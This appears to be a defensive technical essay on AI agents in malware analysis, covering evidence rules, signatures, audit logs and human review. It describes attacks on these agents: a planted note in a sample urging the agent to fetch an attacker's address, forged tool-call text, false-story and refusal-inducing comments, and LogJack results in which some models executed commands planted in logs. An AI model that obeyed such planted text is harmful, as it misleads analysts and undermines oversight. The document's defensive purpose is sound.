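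If a sandbox later recorded the program opening the password store, that event would have its own root, so the count would rise to two and the claim would pass. But the event alone would be far better evidence than the string, no matter how many tools reported the string. Grouping prevents double counting, but it can't make up for a poor rule in step 2. A stricter rule would have rejected all three records at that step, because code that logs a phrase doesn't open the password store.

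### The effect of grouping in RARE-Bench

Santos-Grueiro compared counting with grouping on reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5 had already drafted for RARE-Bench's harmless test programs. The comparison applied both rules to the same claims and cited records, so any difference in the results came from the rules. The table shows how many claims each rule validated.

| Claims | Counting every record | Grouping by source |
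|---|---|---|
| False, with several records from one place in the program | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Supported, in the same study | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False, with the combined output of three tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Supported, with the combined output of three tools | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The three tools, Ghidra, radare2 and angr, analyze compiled code. In 16 of the 32 false cases, their records led to the same place in the program, and step 4 was enough. In the other 16, the records led to different places that derived from one source. Step 4 alone would have let these cases through, but step 5 stopped them.

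To confirm that the table of roots made the difference, Santos-Grueiro replayed decisions from the first study with a false table that gave every record its own root. Grouping then reached the same decision as plain counting in all 384 comparisons.

For half of the programs, the models also wrote reports from one tool's output at a time. No false claim reached the threshold in the 16 cases for each tool. Ghidra's output alone was enough to validate all 16 supported claims, but radare2's was enough for only 9 and angr's for only 5. Keeping several tools and recording where their findings come from seems better than relying on one, because a team would have to know in advance which one to choose.

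The report an analyst reads also has to reflect the decision about each claim. In all 32 false cases with combined output, the software downgraded the false claim, but the model's draft still presented it as true in a free-text field that the rule didn't cover. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having ordinary software write the final report from the checked claims alone.

### Where grouping falls short

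The zeros in the table, like those for the authorisation check, occur because a fixed rule always stops the cases it covers. Santos-Grueiro designed the false claims to rest on shared sources and recorded the links between them in advance. With real malware, the analysis software has to record those links as it works. If it misses one, the rule counts two dependent records as separate evidence.

Some false claims have other causes. With the combined output, the models' drafts led to a validated false claim in 6 of 32 cases with clean programs and in 4 of 32 with harmless extra content. Grouping changed none of these outcomes. Stopping a false claim also doesn't ensure a good analysis. Across 320 cases in the first study, grouping raised the share of responses that were both correct and safe from 41% to 48%, so more than half still failed.

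Records that remain separate after grouping may not be independent either. An attacker could write the credential string in two parts of PrintSync.exe, or add a menu label that agrees with it. These texts have different roots, so the rule would count them as two pieces of evidence even though the attacker wrote both. A consistent false story like ALIBI's exploits the same weakness.

A company could close this gap by counting all text that the sample's author controls as one source. The rule need not apply to working code, because code that opens a password store can do so no matter who wrote it. RARE-Bench didn't test such a rule.

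Asking a model to check its own claims adds limited support for them. In MARS's optional second pass, a model marks each claim as supported, a hypothesis or unsupported. Choi does not treat this pass as independent validation, because both passes use the same model family and much of the same material, so they may make the same errors.

#### From claims to verdicts

Well-supported claims don't guarantee an accurate verdict. In Choi's main comparison, all six models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave a verdict directly than when a formula calculated it from their claims.

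The formula may be part of the problem. It adds up points for each claim's category and severity. A medium-severity claim about a web address is worth one point, and the threshold for "malicious" with Qwen3.5-397B was 3.5. Because the formula doesn't group claims by source, four such claims would be enough, even if all four addresses came from one block of settings in a legitimate updater. The formula also ignores the labels from the second pass, so the experiment can't show whether removing unsupported claims would have helped.

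A team can reasonably let the model give a direct verdict for triage, since Choi found this more accurate. The team should then apply the evidence rules to each claim in a report, because people use those claims to decide what to block, whom to warn and where to search for the malware.

### Checks that need no model

Many claims can be checked with a simple test that gives the same answer every time. A file stores a slash as the byte 2F and an underscore as 5F, so an analyst can settle the dispute over SysJoker's server path by reading one byte. Current .onion addresses contain a checksum, which a short script can verify. Software can also check that each code address cited in a report exists in the sample and that the quoted code matches the code at that address. These checks can't confirm that the model's explanation of the code is correct.

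An analyst could run the program in a debugger set to pause when the decoy function starts. A pause would prove that the function runs. If the program never paused, that would be evidence only about that run and its input, for the same reasons as in any sandbox.

#### Digital signatures

A digital signature can help show whether Merrow made PrintSync.exe, because signing a file requires a secret key. A software maker gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the maker's identity and links it to a public key. The maker then computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with the matching secret key.

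To verify the signature, the analyst's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that it matches the signed one. If someone has changed the program's code since the signing, the check fails. The software must also check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it. The analyst or the software then compares the name on the certificate with the claimed maker, because a valid signature from another company is no evidence that Merrow made the file. Choi and colleagues say ALIBI is not intended to defeat signature validation.

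But criminals can obtain real certificates. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Takes Down Malware-Signing Service Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes Fox Tempest, a group that charged other criminals $5,000 to $9,000 to sign their malware. The group used Microsoft's signing service, and Microsoft thinks it very likely passed the identity checks with identities stolen in the United States and Canada. Each certificate lasted only 72 hours. The signed malware posed as programs such as Microsoft Teams and PuTTY. Microsoft has revoked more than a thousand of the group's certificates, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*, but Windows initially accepted one of the signed programs as legitimate. Comparing the name on the certificate with the real publisher's name would probably have exposed a fake copy of Teams, since a certificate issued to a stolen identity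 should not carry Microsoft's name.

Comparing names may fail when the attacker takes a certificate meant for a real software company. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that an attacker infected support staff's computers at DigiCert, a certificate authority, and found codes for collecting certificates that DigiCert had approved for customers but not yet delivered. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Some had been used to sign Zhong Stealer, a malware family linked to cryptocurrency theft. Outsiders' reports led DigiCert to 11 of the 27, so a revocation check on those 11 would have found nothing wrong before the reports arrived. Analysts should repeat the check when they return to an old case.

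A valid signature supports the claim that someone with Merrow's key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, because the key may have been stolen or Merrow's product may be compromised. A missing signature is only weak evidence that a file is harmful, since many harmless programs are unsigned, including some of the open-source tools in Choi's test set.

If PrintSync.exe is unsigned, only the attacker's text supports the claim that Merrow made it. The analysts can send Merrow the file's hash and ask whether it matches any of the company's releases. A match would be good evidence that the file is Merrow's. If there is no match, the file could still be an altered copy of a Merrow program, and the analysts would have to compare its code with the original.

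## What should be logged?

The analysts need a record of the model's inputs and requests, what the rules allowed, what ran, and which evidence supports each line of the report. Six months after they finish with PrintSync.exe, a colleague may ask why the report lists the link to Merrow as unconfirmed, or whether the agent ever contacted the attacker's server, and they will need that record to answer.

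A model's account of its actions can't replace a log, because the model writes that account from the text in its context window, which includes text from the sample. In Crawford and colleagues' attack, the planted text imitated a second tool call that never took place. A model that treated this text as real would probably list both calls, but the tool server's record would show only one.

The conversation record can also be incomplete. When agent software returns to an earlier step or retries a failed one, it cuts off or repeats part of the transcript. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping records of permissions and executions outside the prompt. RARE-Guard also keeps its table of observations outside the prompt so that, in Santos-Grueiro's words, the model "cannot create provenance by asserting it in text". The model's explanation is still worth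 saving as a record of what the model wrote.

### The fields

| What an investigator needs to know | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the model see? | Sample hash; model and prompt versions; each extracted record, with its location and the tool's version; each retrieval query; the documents returned, with versions and scores |
| What did it ask for? | Tool, exact arguments, stated purpose and cited observations |
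| What did the rules allow? | Decision, reason, version of the rules and any person who gave approval |
| What ran? | Start and end times, result or error, and any changes the action made |
| What supports the report? | Each claim, its status, the observations behind it, the rule applied and the reviewer |

The log should record both the model that the software requested and the model that answered, because they may differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has a separate field for each. For each retrieved document, the log should include the identifier and either the document's version or a hash of the exact passage that the model received, because somebody may edit the document after the search.

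The log should include the tool's version in case someone later discovers a fault. If radare2's developers corrected the error that garbled SysJoker's server path, analysts would want to find every report that relied on the older version. The log should also include the tool names and descriptions that the model received, because Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools over time.

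*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, gives an example log entry for a decision that includes the policy version and a hash of the context used. An investigator can then tell whether a surprising approval came from an old rule or from a mistake in applying the current one. RARE-Guard records the evidence for claims both before and after grouping observations by source, so a reader can see why three citations counted as one.

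### Proposal, authorisation and execution

RARE-Guard records a proposed tool call, the decision about it and its execution as separate events. A single entry such as "fetch page: failed" would not show whether the rules refused the request or the attacker's server received it and returned an error. In the second case, the attacker may know about the analysis.

An approved call may never run, or it may run twice. According to the July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that loses its HTTP connection while waiting for a result must resend the request with a new ID, even though the tool may already have finished the first time. If the log entries for both executions include the original proposal's identifier, an investigator can see that the model proposed the call only once.

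*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) adds another event to log, the change that the action caused. Its tests of approval steps check that approving a request produces a certain effect and that rejecting the request prevents it. A "request denied" message does not prove that nothing happened. For a web request, the firewall's own log provides a separate check.

The log should also include refused calls. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that records every decision to allow or deny a call, and points out that a trace of successful calls can't represent the effect of a denied one. Suppose the software refuses to fetch the address in PrintSync.exe, and the model then tries to look up the server's name with another tool. If the log omits the refusal, the second request looks like an ordinary lookup.

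### A log for PrintSync.exe

This shortened log follows the note to the AI from its extraction to the report, and includes a search that returned the attacker's blog post about Merrow. A real log would timestamp each entry.

| No. | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Case 131; sample hash 9f3c…; question "What does this program do?"; model M-3.2; prompt version 12; permission to read and decompile only |
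| 2 | Observation | O-4: "Component of Merrow Endpoint Guard"; offset 0x5120; string extractor 2.4; the sample's author controls the content |
| 3 | Observation | O-17: note to the AI, with web address; offset 0x5A40; string extractor 2.4; the sample's author controls the content |
| 4 | Retrieval | Query "Merrow Endpoint Guard PrintSync"; returned blog post D-52, version 1, passage 3, score 0.83 |
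| 5 | Model input | Hash of the full prompt and a link to the stored copy; contains O-4, O-17 and D-52 |
| 6 | Proposal | P-1: fetch the address in O-17; stated purpose "updated guidance"; cites O-17 |
| 7 | Decision | P-1 refused; the analyst has permitted no downloads; rules version 9 |
| 8 | Proposal | P-2: decompile the function at 0x401A30; cites O-4 |
| 9 | Decision | P-2 allowed under the permission in entry 1; rules version 9 |
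| 10 | Execution | Ghidra 12.0.3 ran P-2 and returned O-41 |
| 11 | Claim | C-1: "The file contains a note addressed to AI systems"; validated; cites O-17 |
| 12 | Claim | C-2: "Merrow made the file"; hypothesis; cites O-4 and D-52 |
| 13 | Report | Version 1; C-1 under findings, C-2 under unconfirmed leads; reviewed by analyst 7 |

The colleague can now see that the report lists the link to Merrow as unconfirmed because C-2 rests on a string from the sample and a blog post. P-1 has a logged refusal and no logged execution, so the agent apparently never contacted the server. A missing entry would leave a gap in the consecutive numbers, and the firewall's log should show no connection to the address.

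A reader can also trace each finding back to the file. C-1 cites O-17, which gives an offset in a file with a known hash. Anyone with the sample can read the note at that offset without using a model.

### Every report affected by one bad document

Suppose the analysts later learn that the attacker wrote blog post D-52. An investigator can use the log to find the reports that it may have affected:

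1. List every version and passage of D-52, with any stored summaries of it.
2. Search the retrieval entries for them. Nine analyses retrieved at least one.
3. Check the model inputs. In one analysis, the software dropped the passage to save space, so eight models read it.
4. Find the claims that cite D-52. They appear in three reports, which the investigator checks first. The other five also need checking, because a passage can influence a model that doesn't cite it.
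5. Find any notes that the eight analyses saved to the library, and repeat the search for those notes. One such note reached two later analyses. The investigator stops when a round finds no new notes.

The investigator has to recheck ten reports. A search for citations of D-52 would have found only three of them. If the attacker altered a post that was originally accurate, the document's version can shorten the list, because analyses that received the original text are unaffected.

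The investigator should also look for actions that followed from the ten reports, such as releasing a file or unblocking a server, because correcting a report doesn't reverse them.

### Why running the model again is not enough

The investigator might run the model again without D-52 and compare the answers. The comparison can suggest whether the post affected the first answer, but the new answer may differ for other reasons.

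Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, a hosted service often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

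*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab's modified software produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. A company that runs its own model could accept that slowdown for important cases, but customers of a hosted service usually can't choose how the provider batches their requests.

The model itself may also have changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may silently put a new version behind the same name. Setting a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, does not prevent this. OpenTelemetry describes the seed field as making the same result only "more likely".

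The log has to contain the model's answer as well as the settings that produced it. Santos-Grueiro's published materials include the models' stored responses, so anyone can rescore all 528 from the controlled study without calling a model or connecting to the internet. New model calls are a separate step because models, filters and tool versions can change. A company can likewise reapply its authorisation and evidence rules to stored records and get the same decisions, but it should treat a new model run as a new experiment.

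### What the standards require

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover much of a model's inputs and actions, with fields for the retrieval query, each document's identifier and score, and a tool's arguments and result. But these fields are optional, and by default the software should not record prompts or answers, because they are often large and sensitive. A default installation might log that an agent called a page-fetching tool, but not which address it requested.

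A team has to add the remaining fields itself. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for an authorisation decision, a claim's status or a reviewer, and the conventions don't require a document's version. The conventions may also change, since OpenTelemetry marked them as still in development before moving them to a separate repository.

The MCP standard says that clients "SHOULD" log tool usage for audit purposes, so logging is recommended but not required. MCP's own logging feature has a different purpose, which is to let a server send diagnostic messages to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks that feature as deprecated since 28 July 2026 and tells developers of new software not to adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* confirms that the protocol has no replacement for it. Developers should use ordinary program logs or OpenTelemetry instead.

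The same revision removed MCP's session identifiers, so a team that used them to group the calls from one analysis needs to assign each analysis its own case number. The revision also documents how to attach OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers to a request, which lets an investigator match the client's record of a call with the server's.

Neither standard provides as much protection as official guidance recommends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, lists audit trail integrity as a gap and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with.

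### Tampering

A script runner on the analysis machine can edit any log file that its account can write to. The log should therefore be on another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 7 from "refused" to "allowed", its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, or delete the last few entries. The company can detect this by regularly copying the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators don't control.

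A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A compromised analysis machine could report a false result, and the chain would preserve it. The authorisation software and the firewall should therefore write their own entries instead of relying on the analysis machine to report what they did.

Attackers can also try to forge log entries through the sample. If the log is plain text, a string in PrintSync.exe could contain a line break followed by "P-1 allowed", which would look like a separate entry. Storing each entry as structured data, with the sample's text confined to one field, prevents this.

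### Private data and volume

A complete log collects the passwords, server names and victims' documents from every sample in one place. MCP's rules for server messages forbid credentials, personal data and internal details that could help an attacker. An investigation record can't fully follow these rules, because the private text is sometimes the evidence.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store the content separately and log only references to it. Many analysts could then search the log, while only those on the case could open the prompts and extracted text. Sharing labels such as TLP:RED have to stay with the stored content.

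Separate storage also lets the company delete a victim's data without breaking the hash chain, provided the chain covers only the references. Each reference should be a random identifier, because a plain hash could reveal a short password.

Private content can have a short retention period, but the event log should last as long as anyone relies on the reports. An investigator can't trace D-52 through analyses whose log entries have been deleted. The AI provider's copy won't replace the missing entries, since providers usually delete prompts within weeks or months.

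If the log saves every prompt in full, its size grows roughly with the square of the number of requests, because an agent sends the whole conversation again each time. If each of n requests adds k tokens, the saved prompts total k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Cisco Talos's session with IDA Pro involved 161 tasks. If each had been one request that added 1,000 tokens, the full prompts would total about 13 million tokens, of which only 161,000 would be new. The software can avoid this duplication by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces each prompt used, in order.

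Keeping every event and deleting bulky tool output sooner is a better way to save space than keeping only a random sample of the logs, as some companies do. A random sample works for measuring a service's speed, but it could leave out the one refusal that shows an attack.

### Hostile text in the log

The log includes the note to an AI system that the software copied from PrintSync.exe. If the team later asks a model to summarise the log or find out why an analysis failed, that model reads the note too.

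*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this kind of attack on eight models that investigate faults in cloud services. The logs contained planted commands that looked like repair instructions. When the models had permission to fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in 0% to 86% of runs, depending on the model. When told only to investigate and report, seven models almost never did this, but one still did in 30% of runs. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

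Cloud providers' filters missed nearly all of the commands planted in the logs, though they caught the same text outside a log. Models sometimes recognised an attack and still acted on it. One model removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and issued the rest.

Shah didn't test malware logs or the newest models, so the rates may not apply to an analysis team. Whatever the rates are, the safest arrangement is to give a model that reads the log no tools for changing systems or reaching the internet, and to give it the sample's text only when the question requires it. For example, an investigator asking which analyses retrieved D-52 needs only identifiers.

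## What can human review catch, and what makes it independent?

The last entry in the log for PrintSync.exe records a review by analyst 7. If the analyst read only the model's summary, the review could not have caught a false statement consistent with the rest of it. Checking the file itself could have exposed such an error, although people also misread programs, with or without a model's help.

### Reverse engineers working with a model

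The most detailed evidence comes from *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They surveyed 153 people who had used language models to figure out how compiled programs work. About two-thirds found the models useful some of the time, and roughly a quarter found them highly useful. A common complaint was that incorrect answers wasted time.

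The researchers then observed 48 of these people for a total of 109 hours. Half described themselves as novices and half as experts. Each participant analyzed two programs in IDA Pro, with a model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The model could summarize or rename a function, look for security flaws and answer questions. Participants then explained in writing how to extract a secret text from each program. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

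With a model, the novices' rate rose by about 98% and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts gained little. They recognised standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, much faster with a model, but spent longer on two functions with custom logic.

#### Errors that survived

Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one false statement about the program. Ten came from people who used a model and ten from people who didn't, so the model made no difference to how often people were wrong.

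Using a model did lead to a different kind of error. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, where none existed, and in all three cases the model had suggested it. These participants spent more than twice the average time on the functions in question. No participant working without a model made this error.

EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, says in a summary that the model caused false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support that claim, because its 20% covers every misunderstanding, including the half that occurred without a model.

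The study doesn't show how often people catch a model's false statements, because the researchers counted the errors that reached the final explanation but not the suggestions that participants rejected. Participants did reject some, and one expert wrote that the model had reported a memory flaw that wasn't there. Of the 48 participants, 34 said they felt more confident in their solution with a model, but errors were equally common in both conditions, so that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

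Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the model showed no link to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an explanation of the code, though people who already understand a program may also find it easier to name its parts. Either way, a reviewer who can't describe a function in their own words probably hasn't checked it.

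The experiment used contest-style programs with 26 functions each, not live malware. The programs contained no disguised code and no text meant to mislead a model, and participants could not run them. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them to see whether people notice the remaining mistakes.

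Human reviewers can miss a great deal even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Without a model, experts averaged 4.79 points out of 8 on programs that took them about an hour.

### A comparison that the evidence doesn't support

The July 2026 Help Net Security article *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reports a study in which security professionals using generative AI did no better than beginners without it. A reader could easily take this for the NDSS study, in which experts gained little.

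The article summarises *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), which cites a different study, *I’m trying to learn. . . and I’m shooting myself in the foot* (Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues). Mattei and colleagues observed 37 beginners trying to exploit flaws in simple programs and excluded experienced people. They didn't compare professionals with beginners, so their study can't support the claim.

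Twelve of the beginners used language models, and they often failed to notice wrong answers. One asked a model to convert a number into text, received "aahh" instead of "aaah", and built the rest of the solution on the mistake. Seven participants made the opposite error and discarded valid answers because they feared the model had invented them. General suspicion is therefore a poor substitute for checking. An ordinary conversion program would have quickly caught the "aahh" mistake.

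### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for instance by blocking a harmless server that the model called malicious. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the model didn't flag it, for instance by closing the case on a malicious file that the model called benign.

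Raff and colleagues write that training people about the risks of AI doesn't remove this bias. They cite *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), which measured what participants already knew about machine learning but didn't train them about its risks. The 175 adult participants had to tell similar animals apart and judge which of two crowds was larger. Wrong advice from a real image-recognition system lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on each task. People who knew most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most others, but still followed it more than half the time. Videos explaining the system made participants more likely to follow its advice, including when it was wrong.

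A medical trial comes closer to testing the claim about training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that trained people can still be misled, but it had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

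Experience also partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

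Citations can make reviewers less likely to catch a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were more accurate overall with a model, but they resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time when at least one of its sources seemed to support the answer, compared with 92% when none seemed to. Similarly, a malware report that cites a program address after every claim may look checked even if no one has opened the file.

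None of these experiments involved malware, so the size of the effect on an analysis team is unknown, but they do suggest making checking easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An analyst who has to find the sample, start IDA and search for the function will probably check fewer claims than one who can open the file at the right place with one click.

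### What counts as independent

A review is independent if the reviewer examines the original bytes, code or run and can reject the model's claim. When a mistake would be serious, the reviewer should also form a view before reading the model's verdict.

To return to the original, the reviewer opens the file whose hash is in the log and examines the evidence there. If a claim depends on one decompiler's output, the reviewer should read the assembly or use another tool. For a claim about behaviour, they should check the sandbox's record of the run, because the model's description of the run may be wrong.

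Human review works only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the sample and the authority to stop the action. If the software blocks a server after ten minutes unless somebody objects, a reviewer who is too busy to respond approves the block by default. For the most serious decisions, the company should choose a reviewer who did not direct the model's analysis, because whoever directed it may already have accepted the model's explanation.

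The software can hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has saved a preliminary answer, so that the reviewer forms a view first. Asking "Who made this file?" rather than "Did Merrow make this file?" also avoids revealing what the model concluded.

The evidence for this order is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion. In the NDSS study, nine of the ten best performers with a model asked it all their questions about a function the first time they visited that function. This result is a correlation, and the participants were trying to understand unfamiliar code rather than judge a finished verdict. An analyst can reasonably use a model to explore a program, and the company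 can reserve hiding the model's verdict for decisions that are hard to reverse.

A second model's agreement doesn't meet this standard, because it may read the same faulty extract and repeat the same planted story. ESET recommends checking results with several models as well as human experts, and a disagreement between models is a good reason to look closer. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't meet the standard either. They may spot a contradiction, but they can't tell when a plausible sentence is false.

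Even an independent reviewer can believe a false story, because the original file contains it too. The software should therefore show the reviewer which text the sample's author controls.

### Which outputs need review

Much of a model's work needs no formal review. An analyst can use a rough summary to decide which function to read next and lose only a few minutes if the summary is wrong. The outputs in the table need independent review before anyone relies on them, because mistakes in them spread or stay hidden.

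| Output | What a mistake could do | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A benign verdict that closes a case | Malware stays in use and nobody looks again | Whether the verdict rests on evidence that the attacker couldn't simply write |
| An indicator that triggers blocking | The company loses a service that it needs | Whether the sample really uses the address, and who else does |
| Attribution to a person, group or company | Analysts search for the wrong attacker, or accuse an innocent party | Whether the link survives without copied code and planted text |
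| A detection rule | Security software removes harmless programs, or misses the malware | What the rule matches in known malware and in a large set of harmless files |

A detection rule is a pattern that security software looks for on every computer it protects, so one mistake can affect thousands of machines. Suppose a model writes a rule for PrintSync.exe that matches the words "Merrow Endpoint Guard". If the real Merrow product contained the same words, the rule would flag that product on every protected computer that runs it. An attacker could plant the name to cause this. A test on harmless files would expose the problem only if they included Merrow's product, so the reviewer also has to read the rule and ask where its text came from.

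### When there is no answer

An analyst can't tell whether a file is safe from a model's refusal, such as the one GuardBreaker's comment was meant to cause. The same applies when the model reads only part of a file, or when a tool crashes and returns nothing. In all three situations, the software must escalate the case to another method or a person.

Many programs store a verdict in a single field, and a later step may by default wrongly treat an empty field as "nothing found". A company can prevent this by recording the state of the analysis (complete, refused, partial or failed) separately from the verdict. Only a complete analysis should be able to close a case.

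Truncation is the hardest of these to notice, because the model still returns a fluent answer. If the model saw 60 of 400 functions, its verdict applies only to those 60. The software should compare how much material the tools extracted with how much reached the model. It also has to check that the extraction worked, since SentinelLABS's early scripts reported success after IDA had failed to load the sample.

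Trying another model after a refusal is reasonable, but its answer shouldn't replace the refusal. Software that keeps trying models until one replies "benign" gives the attacker several chances to succeed. A fixed script, a sandbox run or a conventional scanner is a better next step, because none of them can refuse a file for mentioning a weapon. The analyst should also look for the text that caused the refusal.

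The file should stay quarantined while it waits for review. Some of the waiting files will be harmless, though, and employees may need them. ESET also warns that attackers could deliberately cause delays by steering agents towards actions that require human approval. If hundreds of files arrive with the same comment, analysts can group them and examine a few first, but they can't assume that the rest contain the same program, because unrelated attackers copy such comments from one another.

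### Reviewing three claims about PrintSync.exe

Suppose the model drafts a report with three claims: the file comes from Merrow and is therefore benign, the program can export saved browser passwords, and the web address in the note is a server that the program contacts and the company should block. The company gives the case to an analyst who has not worked on it. The software shows this analyst the file and three neutral questions but hides the model's answers.

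| Question | What the reviewer finds | Decision on the model's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who made this file? | It has no digital signature. Merrow replies that the hash matches none of its releases, and the code has little in common with Merrow's product. | Reject it, and keep the case open |
| Does it open the browser's password store? | The function that uses the credential string only writes to a log. No other code examined so far opens the store, but one encrypted block remains unread. | Mark it as unresolved, and ask for the block to be decrypted |
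| Which addresses does it contact? | No code refers to the address in the note. In a sandbox run, the program tried to reach a different server. | Reject the claim of contact, and decide separately about blocking |

After saving these answers, the reviewer opens the model's report and its evidence in the log. The claim about Merrow rests on the string and the attacker's blog post. Rejecting the claim removes the reason for the benign verdict but doesn't prove the file is malicious.

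The password claim shows why a reviewer needs more choices than accept and reject. The encrypted block may contain code that exports passwords, so the reviewer rewrites the claim to say that nobody has found such code but part of the file remains unread.

The reviewer makes two separate decisions about the address. They confirm that it is in the file by reading the bytes at the offset in the log. The address leads to a page on a file-sharing site that the company's staff use every day. Blocking the whole site would interrupt their work, so the reviewer approves a block on that page alone. They also ask for a search of the company's network records for visits to the page. Since the program never contacts the page, a visit from a company computer might mean that another AI tool read the note and followed it.

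The new server from the sandbox run needs its own review before anyone blocks it, since it may belong to an innocent party.

### Too many files to review

People can't review every file. In the NDSS study, a small program without disguised code took more than an hour on average, which is far too long for a service of VirusTotal's size. Raff and colleagues suggest that triage systems could send simpler cases to AI and harder ones to people. That would save work, but an attacker can make a dangerous file look simple.

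A company should first review the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that are hard to undo or that affect many computers, like a company-wide detection rule. A one-hour block on a single unfamiliar address can take effect immediately and be reviewed later. Reviewers should check benign verdicts that depend on a file's description of itself before those supported by a verified signature from a known publisher. The model's verdict and confidence shouldn't alone determine the order of review, because planted text can change both.

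Closed cases need random checks. In one configuration, *TRIAGE-CPG* caught 89% of malware and correctly cleared 71% of harmless files. Suppose a company receives 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and gets the same rates. The model would call 650 files benign, including 11 that are malware. Reviewing them all at an hour each would take 650 hours. A random sample of 50 would have about a 59% chance of including at least one of the 11, and a sample of 150 about a 95% chance.

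These figures depend on the reviewer recognising any malware in the sample, and the expert scores in the NDSS study suggest that reviewers will sometimes miss it. The figures also come from a test in which nobody tried to deceive the model. The company can measure its reviewers by secretly adding known malware to the cases they check. If they miss two of ten such files, they have probably missed some real ones too.

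The sample should be random so that an attacker can't predict which files will escape review, with extra checks for risky groups such as files that claim to be security products. When a check finds malware, the analysts should use the log to find and reopen other closed cases with the same planted text, retrieved document or model version.
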